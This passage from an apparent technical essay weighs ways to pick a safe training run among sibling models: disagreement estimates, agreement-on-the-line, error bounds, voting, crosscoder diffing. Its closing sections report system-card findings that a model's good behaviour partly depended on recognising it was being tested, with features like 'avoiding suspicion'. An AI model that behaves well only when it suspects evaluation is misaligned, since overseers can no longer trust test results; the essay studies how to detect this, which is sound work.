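Premise 5 is that comparing siblings catches failures that direct testing would miss, or catches them with fewer resources. A developer who must release one of several finished runs with equal validation scores could instead test them on new inputs, compare their answers, or combine their answers by voting. Looking inside the models is worth the effort only if it leads to a better choice than these simpler methods.

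### A procedure for choosing

The experiments on siblings each cover part of the job. Together they suggest this procedure:

1. Train n siblings and discard any visible failures.
2. Measure the internals of the rest on ID data, using a few measurements fixed in advance.
3. Compare the differences with the baseline difference, which comes from rerunning the method on one sibling and from earlier families whose OOD behaviour the developer already knows.
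4. Divide the siblings into groups that differ by more than the baseline, and look for inputs on which the groups give different answers.
5. Ask someone who knows the task to label those inputs.
6. Choose a sibling from the group that gets them right, or reject every run if no group does.

A known marker, such as a shared misalignment direction or a circuit-based score, can suggest which group to distrust before anyone labels anything.

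In step 4, the useful inputs are those on which nearly all members of one group give one answer and nearly all members of the other group give another. Disagreement alone isn't enough, because healthy CIFAR-10 siblings disagree by accident on about a tenth of ordinary pictures.

Step 5 can require few labels. Inputs on which two siblings agree affect both scores equally, so only the disagreements need labels. If one sibling uses the right cue and the other the wrong one, the first is right on every disagreement. Six labels are then enough, because two equally good siblings would produce a six-to-zero split only 3 per cent of the time. If the better sibling is right on 70 per cent of the disagreements in a two-class task, the developer needs about 50 labels for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

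### How many siblings it takes

The procedure can separate good siblings from bad ones only if the family contains both. If a share p of runs is bad and the runs are independent, all n siblings are bad with probability pⁿ and all are good with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This gives

chance of both kinds = 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Share of runs that are bad | 3 siblings | 5 siblings | 10 siblings | 20 siblings |
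|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 20% | 48% | 67% | 89% | 99% |
| 50% | 75% | 94% | over 99% | over 99% |

With 5 per cent bad runs, a 95 per cent chance of having both kinds takes 59 siblings.

When five siblings look alike, it is hard to tell whether they are all good or all bad. If the probability p that a run is bad is 0.05, they are almost certainly all good, and if p is 0.95, they are almost certainly all bad. Developers rarely know p for hidden failures, and the one bad run in five that Tartaglini and colleagues found is compatible with almost any value.

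Training more siblings does not by itself make the choice safer, because a developer who picks one at random faces the same risk, p, whether there are two siblings or fifty.

### What an alarm is worth

Suppose a marker flags 90 per cent of bad siblings and 10 per cent of good ones. If 5 per cent of 1,000 siblings are bad, it flags 45 of the 50 bad ones and 95 of the 950 good ones. Only 45 of the 140 flagged siblings are bad, or about 32 per cent.

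The same marker is much better for choosing a sibling to deploy than for showing that one is bad. Only five of the 860 siblings without an alarm are bad, so picking one of them lowers the risk of deploying a bad model from 5 per cent to 0.6 per cent. A developer with ten fine-tuned copies can discard any with an alarm, since losing a healthy one matters little. If there is only one enormous run, an alarm that is probably false isn't enough reason to discard it, and the developer would have to investigate instead.

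Real markers are weaker than this. A marker with 73 per cent accuracy on both kinds of sibling would match the hierarchical heads in the parentheses task. About one in eight of its alarms would be correct, and choosing an unflagged sibling would lower the risk only to 1.9 per cent.

A developer can still save work by using an alarm to choose which siblings to test first. With the better marker, they could test 140 models instead of 1,000 and still find 90% of the bad ones. This matters only when each test requires a lot of resources.

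### When the odd one out is the good one

Suppose four of five siblings look alike and the fifth differs. It is tempting to reject the fifth, but it may be the only good run. If each group is either all good or all bad, the odds that the fifth sibling is the bad one are

((1 − p)/p)ⁿ⁻²

The grouping alone doesn't show whether the odd one out is the only bad run or the only good one. If n = 5 and each run is independently bad with probability p, the odds are 64 to 1 that it is the only bad run when p = 0.2, and 64 to 1 that it is the only good run when p = 0.8.

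High values of p do occur. Most of McCoy and colleagues' BERT copies did badly on subject-object swaps, so a developer who rejected unusual copies might have rejected the best one. In the sentence-acceptability task, rejecting the outlier would also have meant rejecting the best one.

If all the siblings share a failure, comparing them doesn't reveal it. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) measures this problem with average wrong agreement, which is how often two models give the same wrong answer, averaged over every pair of models and every test input. In the paper's example, five models and three inputs give 30 comparisons, and the two models make the same mistake in 12 of them, for a score of 0.4. But this calculation requires the right answers, so it can measure a shared failure only after someone has found inputs that expose it.

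Comparing runs can expose a shared failure only if the runs differ in something other than the seed. Changing the architecture may not be enough, since all three architectures that Scimeca and colleagues tested preferred colour. Adding training examples in which the cues conflict is more likely to work, but someone first has to think of which cues could conflict.

### What the alternatives require

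The main rivals to inspecting internals differ in what they require.

| Method | Needs OOD inputs? | Needs their right answers? | Needs several models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct stress test | Yes | Yes | No |
| Disagreement between outputs | Yes | No | Yes |
| Worst-case error bound | Yes | No | Only a specially trained second one |
| Voting | No | No | Yes |
| Comparing internals on ID data | No | Not for finding differences, but usually for judging them | Yes |

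A direct stress test is the obvious choice when someone can name the conflict and label the inputs. The other methods are worth considering when labels or inputs are missing.

### Disagreement as an estimate of error

Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found that two siblings usually disagree on about the same share of inputs as each gets wrong. Two siblings with the same error rate could disagree on no inputs, if they make identical mistakes, or on up to twice that rate, if they never err on the same input. The study trained pairs of image classifiers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. When the members of a pair differed only in starting weights or data order, the test error was typically between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement. The siblings that Summers and Dinneen trained fit this pattern, with error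 and disagreement both at about a tenth.

A simple identity shows what this near-equality requires. For any two models,

average error − disagreement = (share of inputs with the same wrong answer) − ½ × (share on which exactly one model is right)

Disagreement therefore equals error only if these two terms cancel. If siblings share a shortcut, the first term is large and disagreement underestimates the error. McCoy and colleagues' BERT copies were right on about 1 per cent of passive sentences, so two typical copies could disagree on at most about 2 per cent of them, even though each was wrong on about 99 per cent.

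Jiang and colleagues prove that the terms cancel on average if the siblings are well calibrated as a group. The group's predicted probability for an answer is the share of siblings that choose it, so in a calibrated group, answers chosen by 80 per cent of siblings are right 80 per cent of the time.

The two-cue model shows how this can fail. Suppose 80 per cent of siblings follow colour and the rest follow shape. When the cues conflict, two randomly chosen siblings disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. The average error is 0.2 if colour is the right cue and 0.8 if shape is, but the disagreement is 0.32 in both cases.

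In *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, Kirsch and Gal (2022) call the method circular because checking calibration on new data requires the labels the method was supposed to make unnecessary. They also found that calibration gets worse as siblings disagree more, even on in-distribution data, so the estimate becomes less reliable in the cases where the developer needs it most. Jiang and colleagues added the circularity as a caveat to the final version of their paper.

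Results on OOD data are mixed. Jiang and colleagues found that disagreement between pre-trained models roughly matched their error for most pairs of training and test styles in PACS, the set of pictures in four styles. The exceptions were training on photographs and testing on cartoons or sketches, and training on sketches and testing on photographs. Disagreement was well below error for the ResNet-50 siblings of D'Amour and colleagues, which were wrong on 74 per cent of ObjectNet pictures but disagreed on only 51 per cent.

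Disagreement between two siblings is symmetric, so it cannot show which one to deploy. Even a perfect error estimate based on disagreement would give only the family's average error.

### Fitting a line to the agreement

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way to use agreement that doesn't assume it equals accuracy. On many benchmarks, models' ID and OOD accuracies lie close to a straight line after a transformation, Φ⁻¹, that stretches the scale near 0 and 100 per cent. When they do, the ID and OOD agreement between pairs of neural networks lies on nearly the same line. A developer can fit the line from agreement, which takes no OOD labels, and then use it to predict accuracy:

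Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + b

For CIFAR-10 pictures with artificial fog, agreement gives a = 0.870 and b = −0.239. If a model is 95 per cent accurate on ordinary pictures, Φ⁻¹(0.95) is 1.645, so the right-hand side is 1.192 and the predicted accuracy is 88.3 per cent. The line fitted to the true accuracies gives 87.4 per cent.

The next table gives the average error of such predictions in percentage points. It shows results for ALine-D, a version of the method that also uses how often each model agrees with the others on the new data. The fit column gives the R² of the line through the true accuracies.

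| New data | Fit of the line | ALine-D | Model's own confidence | Disagreement alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New pictures of the CIFAR-10 classes | 0.999 | 1.11 | 1.21 | 5.98 |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 0.995 | 1.45 | 1.78 | 3.47 |
| Satellite images | 0.998 | 1.30 | 1.53 | 8.99 |
| Wildlife cameras | 0.738 | 4.95 | 12.12 | 7.35 |
| Cancer tissue | 0.263 | 5.47 | 11.93 | 6.79 |

The method works best when OOD accuracy closely follows ID accuracy. But siblings with equal ID accuracy then have nearly equal OOD accuracy, so none of them is a hidden failure. In the cancer-tissue data, models with the same ID accuracy can differ widely on new data, and the linear relationship between ID and OOD accuracy breaks down. This breakdown is still a useful warning because it also appears in the agreement between models' predictions, so a developer can learn without labels that the validation score is a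 poor basis for choosing a run.

ALine-D can distinguish siblings with equal in-distribution (ID) scores. If their ID agreement is also equal, it predicts the lowest accuracy for the sibling that agrees least with the others on new data. This is risky because, when only one sibling is good, the method will tend to rank it last.

Siblings' ID scores are also too similar to define a line by themselves, and most of the models Baek and colleagues tested differed in architecture. Saved checkpoints from one run can supply the missing variation. With checkpoints alone, the predictions were off by an average of 2.19 points on one reproduction of CIFAR-10.

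Fine-tuned siblings need more care because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) fine-tuned many copies of the same parent models, varying the starting weights of the final layer, the data order or the choice of training examples. Agreement reliably followed the accuracy line only when the final layers started from random weights. When the data order or training examples varied instead, siblings agreed almost as much on OOD data as on ID data, so the method overestimated accuracy. For the image model CLIP on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the average relative error was 15 per cent with random final layers, 37 per cent with different data orders and 36 per cent with different subsets of the data.

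This fits Juneja and colleagues' finding that the strong clusters among BERT copies disappeared when they trained the final classifier first. A developer who wants informative siblings from one parent should therefore give each sibling a new final layer, if the task uses one, instead of only reshuffling the data.

### A worst-case bound

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, ask how bad a model could be, given its behaviour on familiar data. They train a second model, the critic, to agree with the first on familiar data and disagree with it on new data. The discrepancy is

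Δ = disagreement on new data − disagreement on familiar data

If the critic always gave the right answer, Δ would be exactly the rise in the first model's error. So if the trained critic achieves at least as large a Δ as the truth would, then

error on new data ≤ error on familiar data + Δ

For example, if a model has a 5 per cent error on familiar data and the critic disagrees with it on 2 per cent of familiar inputs and 22 per cent of new ones, the limit on its error on new data is 25 per cent. The title includes "almost" because the true labels might differ from the model's predictions more than the critic's do.

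The bound can be too low if training produces a weak critic. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) reran the experiments on 11 image benchmarks and found that a different training objective gave better estimates of the largest possible discrepancy. *ODD* (2025) refines the bound by accounting for the overlap between familiar and new data.

In the two-cue model, this method doesn't help the developer choose between siblings A and B. A critic that follows shape agrees with A on all the training data and disagrees with it on every conflicting input, so A's error on those inputs could be 100 per cent. A critic that follows colour gives the same limit for B. Both limits are correct, but they show only that the training data don't settle which sibling to choose.

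### Voting instead of choosing

A developer can avoid the choice by releasing all the siblings as an ensemble and using the majority's answer. *Ensemble Learning with Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Models for New Physics Searches* (2026) shows when this helps. In a two-class problem,

error of the vote = average error of the members − D_good + D_bad

D_good is how often members disagree with the vote when it is right, and D_bad is how often they disagree with it when it is wrong, both averaged over all inputs. Voting helps if D_good is larger than D_bad.

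Suppose five siblings vote on inputs where the cues conflict. If one sibling follows the wrong cue, the average error is 20 per cent. The vote is right, so the dissent is subtracted, and the vote's error is 20 − 20 = 0. If four follow the wrong cue, the average error is 80 per cent. The vote is wrong, so the dissent from the one good sibling is added, and the vote's error is 80 + 20 = 100 per cent. Voting therefore removes scattered mistakes but makes a shortcut worse when most siblings follow it. It also multiplies the computing needed for each answer by the number of siblings. Eisenstein and colleagues found that their ensembles of reward models still had errors that all the members shared.

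### What internals add when there are no new inputs

Sometimes a developer has no OOD inputs, perhaps because the model will process pictures from a camera that nobody has built yet. The developer then can't use stress tests, output disagreement or the worst-case bound. Siblings that rely on different cues may give the same answers to every input the developer has.

The case for examining the models' internals is strongest here, because it can reveal a difference that no comparison of their answers on the validation data could. Examining internals did this for the two-cue siblings and, less reliably, for the transformers that formed questions.

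The advantage is modest so far because developers can rarely tell from the models' internals alone which group is bad. They still have to design a test based on the difference.

Comparing internals might also help with rare failures. If a sibling misbehaves on one input in 10,000, a developer has to try about 30,000 random inputs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the failure at least once. An internal difference visible on every input would be much easier to find, but experiments on siblings have mostly studied failures that occur often on the right test, so it is not yet clear that this would work.

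### What the siblings cost

For large language models, the main obstacle is the cost of training siblings from scratch. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, but decided against training each with several seeds. They estimated that 25 seeds would cost about 10 million dollars, which they called "ruinously expensive".

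The estimate probably covers all eight sizes. One model of each size takes 136,070 hours on an A100, a powerful graphics processor, so 25 of each would take 3.4 million hours. Ten million dollars then works out at about $2.94 an hour, a plausible rental price. At that price, 25 siblings of a single size would cost:

| Model size (parameters) | A100-hours per run | Cost of 25 siblings |
|---|---|---|
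| 70 million | 510 | $37,000 |
| 410 million | 2,540 | $190,000 |
| 2.8 billion | 14,240 | $1.0 million |
| 12 billion | 72,300 | $5.3 million |

The largest models today take far more computing power to train than any of these. A developer who can afford only one such run has no siblings to compare. If 5 per cent of runs were bad, even five runs would have only a 23 per cent chance of including both a good one and a bad one.

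Repeated fine-tuning takes much less compute. Juneja and colleagues needed about five GPU-hours to fine-tune each copy of BERT on question pairs, so 59 copies would take about 300 GPU-hours. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* evaluated 450 fully fine-tuned language models and used at most four GPUs at a time.

These fine-tuned siblings take little compute to train, but they differ only in ways that fine-tuning introduces. They all inherit any fault in their parent, and they usually differ less than siblings trained from scratch. For large models, premise 5 is therefore most plausible for failures that begin in fine-tuning.

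### Comparing a model with its parent

Model diffing compares a fine-tuned model with its parent, so it doesn't require siblings. One tool for this is the crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that learns a single list of features for two models and gives each feature a direction in both. If a feature's direction is strong in the fine-tuned model and close to zero in the parent, fine-tuning probably introduced the feature.

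*Delta-Crosscoder* reserves part of the list for features that the models don't share. The paper tests this method on ten models fine-tuned to have a known behaviour. It counts a success when the text that activated a feature reflected the behaviour and changing that feature changed the behaviour. The method succeeded on all ten models, while an older crosscoder with designated features succeeded on six and standard crosscoders on four or five.

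The parent is a reference point that siblings don't provide, because the developer knows it came first and has often already tested it. But the comparison can't reveal a fault the parent already had. A deliberately planted behaviour is also probably easier to find than an accidental one. With several fine-tuned siblings, a developer could compare each with the parent and then look for new features that only some of them have.

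Crosscoders may also work for siblings trained from scratch. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) applied them to pairs of models with different architectures, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. It trained each crosscoder on 100 million pairs of activations, matched by token, and checked relevant features by changing them and observing the models' behaviour. Siblings are more alike than these models, so the method should work on them too. However, the features a crosscoder finds may depend on its own random seed, so a developer would need to train several on the same pair before trusting a feature that seems to exist in only one sibling.

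### What laboratories check before release

AI companies examine models' internals before release, but the comparisons they have described are with other versions of a model, not with siblings. Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* compares the model with an earlier snapshot from its training and with its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4.

One of its methods amplifies the difference between two models' outputs. Before choosing each token, it computes

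new model's scores + α × (new model's scores − old model's scores)

Setting α to −1 gives the old model, 0 gives the new one, and 1 gives an exaggerated version of the change. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and one has a probability of 0.1 per cent under the old model and 1 per cent under the new one. Setting α to 1 raises that probability to about 9 per cent, so a rare new behaviour becomes easy to see. Anthropic found that the exaggerated model was blunter and more likely to say that it was being tested. The same calculation would work on two siblings with the same vocabulary, and could help find inputs on which they differ.

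The card also contains some of the best evidence that a model's internals can reveal what a behavioural test misses. In 100 artificial scenarios that offered a chance to misbehave, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did, but its responses expressed suspicion of a test more than 80 per cent of the time. Anthropic then suppressed directions in its activations that seemed to represent this suspicion. Suppressing some of these directions raised misbehaviour to as much as 8 or 9 per cent, while suppressing ten random features caused none. Some of the good behaviour therefore seems to have depended on recognising the test.

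This evidence is limited because the misbehaviour rate stayed below Claude Sonnet 4's ordinary rate of about 11 per cent, the effect was small or absent in other tests, and Anthropic could not rule out that the directions also represented ethical behaviour. But when the researchers suppressed the same directions in the earlier snapshot, which noticed tests less often, it misbehaved more than the final model. The experiment distinguished two versions of one model by how much their good behaviour depended on noticing the test. A developer could run the same experiment on fine-tuned siblings.

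The problem persists in Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic reports in its June 2026 system card that the model's internal representations can largely distinguish tests from real use, although the effects on behaviour have been modest so far. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5 lists sections on model diffing and on monitoring chosen features. *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's work on Claude Mythos Preview, describes features labelled "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion", among others.

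OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, describes both monitoring of the model's written reasoning and an alignment evaluation that can block internal use. Such an evaluation could lead the company to reject a run, but it tests the model directly instead of comparing it with sibling models.

There is no well-known case of a laboratory rejecting a run because of how its internals compared with those of its siblings. Companies publish little about the models they discard, so it may have happened without becoming public.
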